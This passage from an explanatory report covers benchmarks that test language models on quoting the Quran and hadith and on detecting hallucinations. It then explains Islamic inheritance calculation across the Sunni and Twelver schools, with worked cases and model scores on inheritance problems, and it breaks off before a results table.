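The second subtask is to label each quotation correct or incorrect, and the score is the percentage of labels that are right. The hadith with the altered pronoun, for example, should be labeled incorrect. The TCE team did best, with 89.82%. Its program searched the Quran and the hadith collections for the passage closest to each quotation, and a language model then compared the two, word for word for the Quran and more leniently for hadith. It labeled 91.21% of the Quran quotations and 86.63% of the hadith quotations correctly. Labeling every quotation correct would have scored 70%,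 with about three times as many errors as TCE made.

In the third subtask, the system must supply the complete correct text or report that there is none. For the hadith it should restore *ya'lamuha*, and for the verse about Solomon it should report that no correction exists. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly after some optional vowel marks are removed.

HUMAIN came first with 68.18%, but a program that declared every wrong quotation beyond repair would have scored 67.52%. The published percentages fit a test of 308 quotations, which would put HUMAIN ahead of that program by about two quotations. HUMAIN did repair some quotations, but mistakes elsewhere cancelled almost all of that gain.

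The same baseline's wrong quotations in this test included both fabrications and misquotations. Experts could find no real passage behind about two thirds of them, and the remaining third were real texts that the model had altered or cut short. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that preventing errors while the model writes, for example by giving it authentic passages to quote, is more promising than repairing them afterwards. The weak correction scores support their doubts about repair, but the evidence for prevention is thinner, since the adapted Gemma model still got 18% of its Quran quotations wrong with retrieval.

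They also report that systems were consistently better on the Quran than on hadith. This was true for finding and judging quotations, but both teams in the correction subtask did better on hadith, HUMAIN by more than 13 points. One possible reason is that more of the hadith were entirely made up, so "no correction" was the right answer.

Under strict marking, the slip in the hadith about the keys counts as heavily as an invented verse, although it didn't change the meaning. The form *ya'lamuhunna* does occur in another report in *Sahih al-Bukhari*, where Muhammad tells a questioner that the hour of judgment is among five things "none knows but God", and the model may well have mixed the two reports. There are good reasons to insist on every letter of a text that people recite in worship, but a single error rate that counts both kinds of mistake equally can't show how much false teaching a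 model spreads.

Each subtask had its own 104 test answers, so the scores don't show how well a system would do if it had to find, judge and correct in sequence. Only one expert marked each answer.

A separate part of the competition tested search. Given a question such as "What are the signs of the Day of Judgment?", a system had to list up to 20 passages that answer it, best first, from 1,266 passages of the Quran and 2,254 hadith from *Sahih al-Bukhari*. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when every relevant passage is ranked above every irrelevant one. For a question that neither source answers, a system got credit only if it returned nothing. The best of eight teams scored 0.335 on 51 questions. But the specialists who decided which passages counted as answers agreed only weakly, at 0.283 for the Quran and 0.235 for hadith on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So part of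 the low score reflects the difficulty of deciding what answers a religious question.

### Correct words with a wrong reference

The 2025 competition ignored verse numbers and the names of transmitters, so a model could quote a weak report from a minor collection, credit it to al-Bukhari, and get full marks. To close this gap, the 2026 edition divides each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, the isnad (chain of transmitters) and the claimed source, according to IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* Systems must find these fragments, judge each one separately, and correct false verses and hadith. In a fourth subtask, they must decide whether the citation is relevant to the question, because an accurately quoted verse about fasting does not support a ruling on divorce.

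Teams had until 1 August 2026 to submit their systems. Magdy (2026), in *Call for Participation*, limits these to models of 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the results will describe what small systems can do. The host conference meets from 24 to 29 October 2026, according to HalluScoring's *Call for Participation*.

A model can also give the right main answer with a wrong supporting detail. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Arabic questions, 1,000 of them on Islamic knowledge, and had the Arabic model Fanar-1-9B answer them. One question is which sura contains two places where the reciter should prostrate. Fanar replied that it is al-Hajj, at verses 18 and 29. The sura and verse 18 are right, but the second place is verse 77. Bekhouche and colleagues label the whole answer hallucinated and mark "29" as the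 faulty part.

By this standard, 49.7% of Fanar's Islamic answers contained at least one error, compared with 35.3% of its history answers. A second reviewer almost always agreed with the expert on whether an answer contained an error (Cohen's kappa 0.92). Longer answers have more chances to fail, because a single false detail is enough. Across all four subjects, 20% of answers of five words or fewer contained an error, compared with 59% of answers of 16 to 30 words.

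Most errors in history, science and geography were factual, such as a wrong date or place. In the Islamic answers, 61% of errors were faults of evidence: a claim tied to the wrong verse or book, a statement credited to someone who never made it, or a detail that the sources don't support. A score for the main answer alone would miss many of these. The figures describe one fairly small model, and other models may fail differently.

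Fanar's answers then became test material for a competition in detecting errors, which Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, describe. In the Islamic part, a system first decides whether an answer contains an error, and then picks the correct answer from six similar options. The score is

½ × *F1* + ½ × *A*,

where *F1* is the average over the two labels, sound and hallucinated, and *A* is the share of questions on which the system gets both the label and the option right. Random guessing at both steps would score about 29%. Systems could have at most 13 billion parameters and could not search any texts.

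The test had two versions. In the blind version, the system gets only the question and Fanar's answer when it chooses the label. In the assisted version, it also gets the six options.

| System | Assisted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Anhnamxtanh | 88.2 | 85.9 |
| Hashtag AI | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| DzairVerse | 78.8 | 75.8 |
| Organisers' baseline | 66.2 | 62.8 |

The winning team adapted ALLaM-7B to choose the true option and, separately, the option that best matches Fanar's answer. If the two choices are the same, the system accepts Fanar's answer as sound. Alansari and colleagues list 200 test questions for this part, but Bekhouche and colleagues give the size of the Islamic test set as 400. On 200 questions, a lead of a few points could be due to chance.

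All these systems also learned from answers by Fanar and were tested on answers by Fanar, which is easier than checking an unfamiliar model. Scores can drop considerably when the material changes. In another part of the competition, which covered many subjects, the measure was the probability that a system would rate a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%. The leading system scored 94% on the development questions but 77% on the test questions, which all came from a set selected because models tend to get them wrong.

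### What the checkers miss

Ziani (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, examined the mistakes of his own system, an adapted 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one case, the system accepted an answer from Fanar that credited the prayer "Our Lord, judge between us and our people in truth" to the prophet Hud. The words are in Quran 7:89, but the speaker there is Shu'ayb. Both prophets warn a people who reject them, so the prayer would suit either, and the system seems to have checked whether the attribution was plausible instead of whether it was true.

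In another case, the system correctly rejected Fanar's answer about which of Muhammad's companions died last, but then chose the option that gave the same answer. A program can evidently learn to recognise a doubtful answer without being able to identify the correct one.

Ziani also found a fault in the answer key. When asked which verse makes fasting obligatory, Fanar gave 2:185, while the key has 2:183. Either answer is defensible, since 2:183 states that fasting is prescribed and 2:185 commands whoever is present in the month of Ramadan to fast, but a system that accepts 2:185 loses marks. His reported score of 91.2% doesn't belong in the table above because he calculated it on 600 questions from the released data, gave credit for a correct option even when the label was wrong, and trained the system on 600 examples from an earlier edition of the same collection, which may overlap with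 the test.

*Visual Sanad* (2026) also reports that the main weakness in checking Quranic citations in images, such as the verse cards that circulate on social media, is accepting too many false ones. Strong models can tell true citations from false ones, but many open-weight models do this poorly and are heavily biased towards answering "valid". This bias is hard to see in an accuracy score when most citations are genuine. In IslamicEval's second subtask, a checker that accepted everything would have scored 70% without catching any errors.

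### Withholding a verdict when models disagree

Every system in the 2025 competition had to commit to an answer on every quotation. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin let the checker abstain if it can't confirm the quotations in an existing answer. This is separate from whether the model that answers the user should decline.

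The method requires no retraining. It combines seven model outputs for each wrong quotation, some taken from earlier work by others and some from new runs with models of different families. It then calculates the share of outputs that disagree with the majority. If five restore *ya'lamuha* and two propose something else, that share is two sevenths, or about 0.29. When the share is above a threshold, the checker gives no verdict and a person has to review the quotation.

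The threshold determines how many errors get through. Rushdi and colleagues set it with quotations whose correct answers they knew, which they split 60/40 for calibration. Suppose that at some threshold the checker gives *n* verdicts on the calibration quotations and *k* of them are wrong. The observed error rate *k*/*n* may be low by luck. The Clopper-Pearson method therefore finds an upper bound, the error rate *p* at which a result this good or better would be so unlikely that it has only a small probability δ:

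Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

If the checker makes no errors in 50 verdicts and δ is 5%, the upper bound on its error rate is still 5.8%.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that the chosen threshold did well by luck. The union bound corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, the same perfect record supports a looser bound of 10.1%. A designer can then choose the threshold that answers the most quotations while keeping the bound below the highest acceptable error rate. With high probability, the error rate among the verdicts given is no higher than the bound, provided that new quotations resemble the calibration sample. A checker calibrated on the output of six small models from 2025 has no such guarantee for a newer model that makes subtler mistakes.

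On the development set of the correction subtask, the method beat the competition's best score once it withheld 14% of its verdicts. When it withheld 44%, 94% of the verdicts it gave were correct. Out of a hundred wrong quotations, it would judge about 53 correctly and three incorrectly, and leave 44 for a scholar to examine. Rushdi and colleagues use the competition score only as a reference, because the answers to the official test are not public. The development set also contains only 50 model answers.

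The correct answer in this subtask is either the restored text or a finding that no such text exists. In the official test, no such text existed in about two thirds of cases. If the development set is similar, the seven outputs may agree mostly on invented quotations and disagree on the ones that need repair, and the 94% would then be little evidence of skill at restoring scripture. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models share training data. If a misquoted hadith is common online, all seven outputs may repeat it, and the checker will accept the error.

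## How Islamic inheritance shares are calculated

The Quran gives the core of Islamic inheritance law in three verses, 4:11, 4:12 and 4:176. The verses assign fractions of an estate to certain relatives, but in many families the fractions don't add up to one, so jurists had to decide who takes a surplus and who bears a shortfall. A model could therefore quote all three verses correctly and still be unable to divide an estate. The jurists' rules form a procedure that a reader can follow by hand. Muhammad Jawad Mughniyya, a Lebanese Shi'i jurist, sets them out for the four Sunni schools and the Twelver Shi'i school in *Inheritance*, a chapter of his handbook on the five schools.

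### The procedure

The estate first pays for the funeral, the debts and any bequests. Bequests are normally limited to a third of what remains after debts. Some people cannot inherit, however close they were to the deceased, including anyone who murdered the deceased and non-Muslim relatives of a Muslim. Under the rules most Sunni jurists follow, dividing the rest takes six steps.

1. List the surviving relatives, with the exact relationship and the number of each. A brother may be a full brother, a paternal half-brother (same father) or a maternal half-brother (same mother), and different rules apply to each.
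2. Apply blocking (hajb), by which one relative excludes another or reduces the other's share. A son or a father excludes all the brothers and sisters. A daughter excludes only the maternal ones. Nobody can completely exclude a parent, a child, a husband or a wife.
3. Assign the fixed shares in the table below.
4. Give the residue, if there is any, to the residuary heirs. These are mainly men related to the deceased through men, and the nearest comes first: son, son's son, father, father's father, full brother, paternal half-brother, then nephews, uncles and cousins on the father's side. A son shares the residue with the daughters and takes twice as much as each of them. Full brothers and sisters share in the same way.
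5. Add up the fixed shares. If they exceed the estate, reduce them all in proportion ('awl). If they fall short and there is no residuary heir, return the surplus to the fixed-share heirs in proportion (radd), but give none of it to a husband or wife.
6. Convert the fractions to whole-number parts, so that each person receives a whole number of them.

In the table, "child" includes a son's child but not a daughter's child.

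| Heir | Fixed share | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1/2 | The wife left no child |
| | 1/4 | She left a child |
| Wife, or all wives together | 1/4 | The husband left no child |
| | 1/8 | He left a child |
| Daughters | 1/2 for one, 2/3 for two or more together | There is no son |
| Mother | 1/3 | No child, and at most one brother or sister |
| | 1/6 | A child, or two or more brothers or sisters |
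| Father | 1/6 | There is a child; he also takes any residue if there is no son or son's son |
| Maternal half-siblings | 1/6 for one, 1/3 for two or more together | No child, father or father's father |
| Full sisters | 1/2 for one, 2/3 for two or more together | No child, father, father's father or full brother |

In a simple case, a man dies leaving a widow and two sons. The widow takes 1/8 (2/16) because there are children, and the sons split the remaining 7/8 as residuary heirs, receiving 7/16 each.

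The mother's share is harder to get right. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 12,500 inheritance problems in Arabic, discusses a family in which the heirs are the two parents and the other relatives include four maternal half-sisters. The father blocks the half-sisters from inheriting, but they still count as siblings, which lowers the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. The father takes the remaining 5/6.

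The table leaves out an exception. When the heirs are a husband or wife and both parents, the mother takes a third of what remains after the spouse's share. With a husband, he gets 1/2, the mother 1/6 and the father 1/3. If the mother took a third of the whole estate, she would get twice as much as the father, which Sunni jurists thought could not be what the verse meant. Twelver jurists give her the full third because the verse states no such restriction.

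### Three cases worked through

In one of the sample questions that Bouchekif and colleagues print, the deceased leaves two wives, five daughters and two maternal brothers. The daughters block the maternal brothers, so the estate is divided between the wives and the daughters. The wives share 1/8 because there are children, and the daughters share 2/3 because there is no son. These shares add up to 3/24 + 16/24 = 19/24, so 5/24 of the estate is left over.

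There is no residuary heir to take the surplus, since a maternal brother is related to the deceased through a woman. Radd therefore applies, and because it excludes the wives, the whole surplus goes to the daughters. Their combined share rises from 16/24 to 21/24, or 7/8. Each wife gets 1/16 of the estate and each daughter gets 7/40. The least common multiple of 16 and 40 is 80, so the estate is divided into 80 parts, with 5 for each wife and 14 for each daughter.

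**A mother and one daughter.** The mother's 1/6 and the daughter's 1/2 add up to 4/6, and there is again no residuary heir to take the remainder. Their shares are in the ratio 1 to 3, so under radd the mother receives 1/4 of the whole estate and the daughter receives 3/4.

A spouse complicates the ratio. Suppose that the heirs are a wife, a mother and two daughters, with fixed shares of 1/8, 1/6 and 2/3. They total 23/24. The wife keeps exactly 1/8, and the mother and daughters divide the other 7/8 in the ratio 1 to 4. In general, if a spouse has the share *w* and the other fixed shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, radd changes each *s* to

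*s* × (1 − *w*)/(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …).

Here the mother's share becomes 1/6 × 7/8 ÷ 5/6 = 7/40. Each daughter has 14/40 and the wife 5/40.

If a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother, the wife is due 1/8, the daughters together 2/3 and each parent 1/6. In twenty-fourths, these shares are 3 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 27, which is more than the whole estate. Under 'awl, each heir keeps the same number of parts, but the estate is divided into 27 parts instead of 24, so every share shrinks in the same proportion. The wife receives 3/27 (1/9), the daughters together 16/27 and each parent 4/27. Unlike radd, 'awl changes the spouse's share.

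### The same family under different schools

Suppose a woman leaves a husband, a mother, two maternal brothers and two full brothers. The husband's 1/2, the mother's 1/6 and the maternal brothers' 1/3 use up the estate. Full brothers have no fixed share, so they receive nothing under the ordinary procedure, even though they are related to her through both parents.

Jurists call this the donkey case. The caliph Umar is said to have ruled against the full brothers until one of them argued that, even if their father were a donkey, they still had the same mother as the maternal brothers. Umar then let them share in the third. According to Mughniyya, the Maliki and Shafi'i schools follow this second ruling, so each of the four brothers receives 1/12. The Hanafi and Hanbali schools give each maternal brother 1/6 and the full brothers nothing.

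Early reports on the hadith website Hadith Unlocked contain both arguments. One is that full brothers are residuary heirs, so they receive only what remains, even if that is nothing. The other is that all the brothers have the same mother, and sharing a father can only bring the full brothers closer to the deceased. The second argument doesn't apply to paternal half-brothers, and *Fara'id*, the inheritance book of Malik's *Muwatta*, excludes them from the shared third because they are not the mother's children.

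Twelver jurists reach a different result again. *Some Peculiarities of the Law of Inheritance*, a study of early Shi'i law, explains that they rank blood relatives in three classes and that anyone in a nearer class excludes everyone in a more distant one. Parents and descendants form the first class, grandparents and siblings the second, and uncles and aunts the third. In the donkey case, the mother therefore excludes all the brothers and takes the half that the husband leaves.

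Twelver law also rejects 'awl. In the case of the wife, two daughters and both parents, it leaves everyone's share intact except the daughters':

| Heir | Share before adjustment | Sunni schools | Twelver school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 3/24 | 3/27 (11.1%) | 3/24 (12.5%) |
| Father | 4/24 | 4/27 (14.8%) | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| Mother | 4/24 | 4/27 (14.8%) | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| Two daughters together | 16/24 | 16/27 (59.3%) | 13/24 (54.2%) |

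Sunni jurists rely on another precedent from Umar. A woman had died leaving a husband and two sisters, whose shares of 1/2 and 2/3 added up to 7/6. Umar consulted the Prophet's companions and reduced everyone's share in proportion, over the objection of Ibn Abbas. Twelver jurists side with Ibn Abbas and argue that God would not have assigned shares that cannot all be paid. They reduce only the daughters' or sisters' shares, because the Quran sets a higher and a lower share for a husband, a wife and a mother, and the lower one serves as a minimum. Daughters and sisters have no such minimum, and they lose their fixed share when they have a brother.

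In a report published on Thaqalayn, a website of Shi'i hadith, the fifth Imam, Muhammad al-Baqir, attacks 'awl with an example. A woman leaves a husband, a mother, maternal siblings and a paternal half-sister, whose shares add up to nine sixths of the estate. 'Awl reduces the half-sister's share from 3/6 to 3/9. A paternal half-brother in her place would have received nothing, because he would have been a residuary heir and the other shares would have used up the estate.

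In practice, Sunni and Twelver law differ most over daughters. If a man leaves one daughter and one full brother, the Sunni schools give each of them half, whereas Twelver law gives the daughter everything. The Sunni rule rests on a hadith that assigns the remainder to the nearest male relative. Twelver jurists reject the hadith because they consider its transmitter Tawus unreliable. They also object that the rule can treat a son worse than a cousin. A son with ten sisters inherits 2/12, or 1/6, but if a male cousin takes his place, the daughters receive 2/3 and the cousin 1/3. Mughniyya reports that some Lebanese Sunni families with only daughters have become Shi'i to keep brothers and uncles from inheriting alongside the daughters.

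Even the four Sunni schools disagree about radd. The Hanafi and Hanbali schools return a surplus to the heirs, but under the classical Maliki and Shafi'i rule it goes to the public treasury. Under that rule, the mother and daughter would keep 1/6 and 1/2, and the treasury would receive 1/3. Mughniyya cites a Shafi'i manual in which the surplus goes back to the heirs if there is no properly run treasury, for instance because the ruler is unjust. So the 7/8 for the five daughters is the Hanafi and Hanbali answer, and a Shafi'i jurist could reach it only after judging that there is no properly run treasury.

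Grandfathers cause another dispute. Bouchekif and colleagues work through a case with four daughters of a son's son, a father's father, two full brothers and five full sisters. With no nearer descendants, the four great-granddaughters take the daughters' 2/3. The grandfather takes whichever is greatest of three amounts:

- a sixth of the estate;
- a third of what the great-granddaughters leave, which is 1/9;
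- the share he would have as one more brother, which is 2/11 of that remainder, or about 6% of the estate.

The grandfather therefore takes the sixth. The last sixth goes to the brothers and sisters and is divided into nine units, because each brother receives twice as much as each sister. Multiplying the original six parts by nine gives 54 parts. Each great-granddaughter receives nine, the grandfather nine, each brother two and each sister one. Abu Hanifa, however, held that a grandfather excludes brothers and sisters just as a father does. In his view, the grandfather would receive 18 of the 54 parts and the siblings none.

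### Exact answers, and programs that already compute them

Answers can still be graded exactly despite these disputes if the examiner states which rules apply. Bouchekif and colleagues tell models to follow the majority of jurists. That settles the grandfather's share, but according to Mughniyya, the Sunni schools are split two against two on the donkey case, so the instruction doesn't determine an answer there.

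Once the rules are clear, inheritance is better suited to testing than most of Islamic law because the answer is a set of numbers that a program can check, and the shares must add up to one. An examiner can also check the intermediate steps, such as who inherits, who is blocked, which fractions apply and whether the case needs 'awl or radd.

An early mistake can make every final share wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a model fails to block the two maternal brothers in the case with two wives and five daughters. It gives them 1/3, which raises the total from 19/24 to 27/24, so it applies 'awl instead of radd. The wives' share falls to 1/9 and the daughters' to 16/27, while the brothers receive 8/27 when they should receive nothing.

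However, a question about a single heir can hide a mistake. A model that correctly blocks the brothers but omits radd still gives the wives 1/8, so a test covering only the wives' share would mark it right.

Software can calculate these shares without a language model. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) traces inheritance software from a 2016 program for basic shares to later programs that handle blocking, 'awl and radd. Bouchekif and colleagues took the answers to their own questions from an online calculator, where the user selects each type of relative and enters how many there are. Experts then added explanations, and the team turned the calculator entries into ordinary Arabic questions.

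Two inheritance calculators with flawless arithmetic could give a Hanbali family different answers because they may use different rules. FaraidEngine's *Complete Dispute Matrix* describes disagreements between schools as program settings, including whether full brothers join the shared third. FairShare's help page, *Musharakah (المشتركة)*, lists the Hanbalis among the schools that let them join, but Mughniyya says the Hanbalis exclude them. Mughniyya is the better authority here because he cites *al-Mughni*, a standard Hanbali work.

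The user also has to describe the family correctly. People may write "my brother" without saying whether he has the same mother, or leave out a debt. If an heir dies before the family divides the estate, that share passes to the heir's own heirs, so the order of deaths matters. If the widow is pregnant and the family can't wait for the birth, Hanafi jurists set aside one son's share for the unborn child, and Twelver jurists set aside two. Someone has to recognise that these rules are needed before a calculator can apply them, and a language model could help by reading the family's own account.

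## How models perform on Islamic inheritance cases

In 2025, researchers mostly tested models on inheritance cases by having them choose a share from a list of options. In 2026, the models had to solve the whole case, and a program marked each step. The best commercial models did well on both kinds of test. Models that anyone can download did badly on both until researchers trained them for the task or gave them solved cases to work from.

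### Multiple choice in 2025

The 2025 questions come from the inheritance part of QIAS 2025, a competition Bouchekif and colleagues ran. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned fatwas from the website IslamWeb into six-option multiple-choice questions, and four specialists in Islamic studies reviewed them.

In one sample question, a man leaves a son, a daughter, a wife, both parents, a full brother, an uncle and three cousins. The model must choose whether the father receives 4, 9, 12, 13, 24 or 26 parts of the estate. The son blocks the brother, the uncle and the cousins from inheriting. If the estate is divided into 24 parts, the wife receives 3 and each parent 4, which leaves 13 for the son and daughter. The son receives twice as much as the daughter, and 13 doesn't divide evenly by three, so the estate is divided into 72 parts instead and the father receives 12. The options 9, 13 and 26 are the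 correct numbers for the wife, the daughter and the son, so a model that solves the case but answers for the wrong relative will still match one of the options. The option 4 is the father's number before the conversion to 72 parts.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* compared seven models on 1,000 such questions, half beginner-level and half advanced. The models received no worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

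| Model | Beginner | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar, Islamic version | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM-7B | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

With six options per question, random guessing scores about 17%. ALLaM scored 27.8% on the advanced questions, which is what someone would score on average by knowing about 13% of the answers and guessing the rest.

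GPT-4.5 falls by more than 25 points from the beginner questions to the advanced ones, while o3 and Gemini fall by two. o3 and Gemini are reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is an advantage in a procedure where each step depends on the one before. AlDahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, found further evidence for this on the same 1,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5% when prompted for only a letter and 70.1% when prompted to work step by step. The longer prompt also listed the steps (name the heirs, assign the fixed shares, check for blocking, distribute the rest), so some of the gain may come from being told the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 91% with either prompt.

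Tuning a model for reasoning doesn't make up for gaps in its knowledge of the law. A version of ALLaM that its developer had tuned for reasoning and mathematics scored 29.2% on the same test, almost ten points below ordinary ALLaM.

The fatwas behind the questions were already online, and the models had presumably trained on many of them. That makes the weaker models' failures more striking, but it also means that o3 and Gemini may have recalled some answers instead of working them out. Newer models may also have trained on the more than 10,000 questions and answers that the competition gave participants. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic models, still includes the competition's development questions among its tests.

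### What the models got wrong

Every model had to justify its choice, so specialists could examine its reasoning as well as its answer. They looked at the 142 questions that all four of the weaker models got wrong, and sorted the errors of three of these models by type. The table shows the percentage of these questions with each type of error.

| Error | ALLaM | Fanar | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule, wrong heirs or wrong citation | 38.0 | 47.9 | 44.4 |
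| Misread question | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Simple arithmetic | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Adjustment: whole-number parts, radd or 'awl | 54.2 | 43.7 | 50.7 |

Some of the errors over rules are very basic. In one case a man left an only son, his mother and his paternal grandmother, and Fanar replied that an only son excludes everyone else, so the mother gets nothing. The Quran gives her a sixth. LLaMA supported one answer by citing 4:32 as saying that women receive "a quarter of what they earned". No verse says this, though 4:32 does speak of what men and women have earned, which may be where the wording came from.

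About half of all the errors concerned the conversion to whole-number parts, and many of these would not change what any heir receives. In the question about the father, an answer of 4 means 4 parts out of 24, which is the same sixth of the estate as 12 out of 72. Gemini made this kind of mistake in a case with a wife, four daughters, three full brothers and five full sisters. Its answer gave the wife 3 parts, her share out of 24, and included a note that the case still needed converting. The full conversion gives her 33 parts out of 264, which is also an eighth. The examiner was right to mark the answer wrong, because the question asked for the converted number, but readers should discount such errors when estimating how often a model would misdirect someone's money.

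Other errors in the same group are more serious. In one case, a man leaves a wife, whose share is 1/4, and a full sister, whose share is 1/2. Gemini gave only these shares and left a quarter of the estate unassigned, when radd should have raised the sister's share to 3/4. ALLaM failed on 'awl in a case with a husband, both parents and one daughter. Their shares add up to 13/12, so the estate should be divided into 13 parts, but ALLaM answered 12, the number before the increase.

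Sorting the errors involves some judgement. ALLaM was asked what a wife receives from 24,000 when her husband also left a daughter, his mother and a sister, and it answered 6,000. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* counts this as bad arithmetic, because the wife is due an eighth, which is 3,000. But ALLaM wrote that a wife takes an eighth when there is *no* child, and that there was none. A childless man's widow is due a quarter, which is 6,000. The model may well have divided correctly and applied the wrong rule, in which case the arithmetic row is slightly too high and the rules row slightly too low.

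Gemini got only 13 of the 142 questions wrong, but the published breakdown lists errors on 14.8% of them, or about 21, so for Gemini it must count more than wrong choices. Its mistakes tended to involve less common rules. On a question about the Maliki rule for an intersex heir whose sex can't be determined, Gemini gave Shafi'i reasoning. In another question, a Christian's son converted to Islam after his father died. The son inherits because they had the same religion when the father died, but Gemini missed the significance of the date.

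### Correct choices with invalid reasons

The specialists also read the justifications for 40 correct choices. Errors of law or comprehension appeared in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's. (The last figure can't be an exact share of 40, so it is best read as "nearly half".) Gemini's justifications were consistently sound.

In one of these answers, Fanar correctly gave a mother a sixth, but its stated reason was that the deceased had left a child. The question mentioned no child, and the mother's share was a sixth because the deceased had several brothers and sisters. A wife also survived, and assuming a child would have wrongly cut her share from a quarter to an eighth. The correct answer about the mother therefore does not show that the model would divide the rest of the estate properly, let alone that it follows the jurists' method.

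LLaMA similarly gave the right type of inheritance for a full brother, and backed it with a hadith that no collection contains.

### A vote of three models

For the competition, AlDahoul and Zaki ran o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,000 new questions. Individually, the models scored 88.4%, 88.1% and 87.9%. Taking the majority answer raised the score to 92.7%, which won third place.

The gain came from cases where one model slipped and the other two didn't. If the errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right about 96% of the time:

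*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.881.

The actual error rate of 7.3% is almost twice what it would be if the models made errors independently. The three models evidently tend to fail on the same questions, and voting can't correct an error that two of them share. Two of the three come from Google, and some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key.

A fine-tuned version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked first in the competition, according to Bouchekif and colleagues. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. When AlDahoul and Zaki fine-tuned models on the competition's questions, GPT-4o's score rose from 70.1% to 86.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 91.5% to 74.6%. They suspect Gemini's score fell because the training examples gave only the correct letter, with no reasoning. A model that already worked through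 the steps may have learned to skip them. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by training the same model on examples with full solutions.

### From choosing an answer to solving the case

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing who inherits what. MAWARITH, the collection of 12,500 problems that supplied several of the worked cases above, was built to test that knowledge. Each answer must list the heirs, the blocked relatives, the initial fractions, any adjustment and each heir's final share. The cases include 36 types of relative, with up to 12 types in one family. Bouchekif and colleagues reserved 500 cases for testing and 12,000 for training.

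They mark the answers with a formula called MIR-E, which combines four scores between 0 and 1:

MIR-E = 0.3*H* + 0.3*S* + 0.1*A* + 0.3*D*.

- *H* is for the heirs. It is an F1 score over the types of relative who inherit, multiplied by the share of correctly identified types for which the model also has the right number of people.
- *S* is the share of the true heirs whose initial fraction, before any adjustment, is within 0.1 of the correct one.
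- *A* is 1 if the model correctly says that the case needs 'awl, radd or neither, and 0 if it does not. It is also 0 whenever *H* or *S* is below 1, because a correct label that follows from the wrong shares is only luck.
- *D* is calculated like *S*, but for the final shares.

Take again the family with two wives, five daughters and two maternal brothers, and the model that forgets to block the brothers and so applies 'awl instead of radd. The correct solution has two types of heir. The model has three, including both correct ones, so F1 is (2 × 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. The numbers of people are right, which makes *H* 0.8. The initial fractions for the wives and daughters, 1/8 and 2/3, are correct, so *S* is 1. *A* is 0 because *H* is below 1. In the final division, the wives have 1/9 where they should have 1/8, a difference of 0.014 that passes. The daughters have 16/27 where they should have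 7/8, which is far outside the tolerance. *D* is therefore 0.5, and the total is

0.3(0.8) + 0.3(1) + 0.1(0) + 0.3(0.5) = 0.69.

This answer gives almost 30% of the estate to two men who should receive nothing, yet still earns more than two thirds of the marks. An answer that blocked the brothers but did not apply radd would get 0.75.

The figure of 0.69 depends on the program applying the tolerance of 0.1 to fractions between 0 and 1, and comparing the combined final share of all the wives or all the daughters. Bouchekif and colleagues state the scale from 0 to 1 for the initial shares, but the answer format lists each *person's* final share, and lists it as a percentage too. If the program compares fractions per person, each daughter's 0.119 is within the tolerance of the correct 0.175, *D* rises to 1 and the answer scores 0.84. If it compares percentages, with a tolerance of a tenth of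 a percentage point, the shares for both types of heir are marked wrong and the answer scores 0.54.

The published results slightly favour the strict reading. If shares are scored as fractions per person, an heir due less than a tenth of the estate would be marked correct even if the model gave that heir nothing, and large families contain many such heirs. But the weaker models scored only 0.18 to 0.27 for the final division. It is hard to score that low under such a lenient rule unless the models also left out many heirs or gave answers that the program couldn't read.

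Errors in the initial fractions could also go unpenalized. On the stated scale, 1/4 and 1/6 differ by only 0.083, so a model could give a husband a sixth instead of the quarter he is due without losing a mark in *S*.

Bouchekif and colleagues also mention penalties for missing heirs, extra heirs, and relatives whom the model wrongly blocked or admitted, but they give no amounts. The formula doesn't include these penalties, so the true score for the example could be lower than any of these three. The penalties can't matter much outside the heir score, because applying the four weights to the published stage results reproduces each model's total to within 0.006. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, give different weights for the same measure, including a separate weight of 0.2 for naming the blocked relatives, so MIR-E scores from different sources may not be comparable.

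### Where the solutions broke down

The team tested six models on the 500 cases. The table's last three columns are cumulative. A case counts under "shares" only if the model also identified the right heirs, and under "adjustment" only if the heirs and shares were also right.

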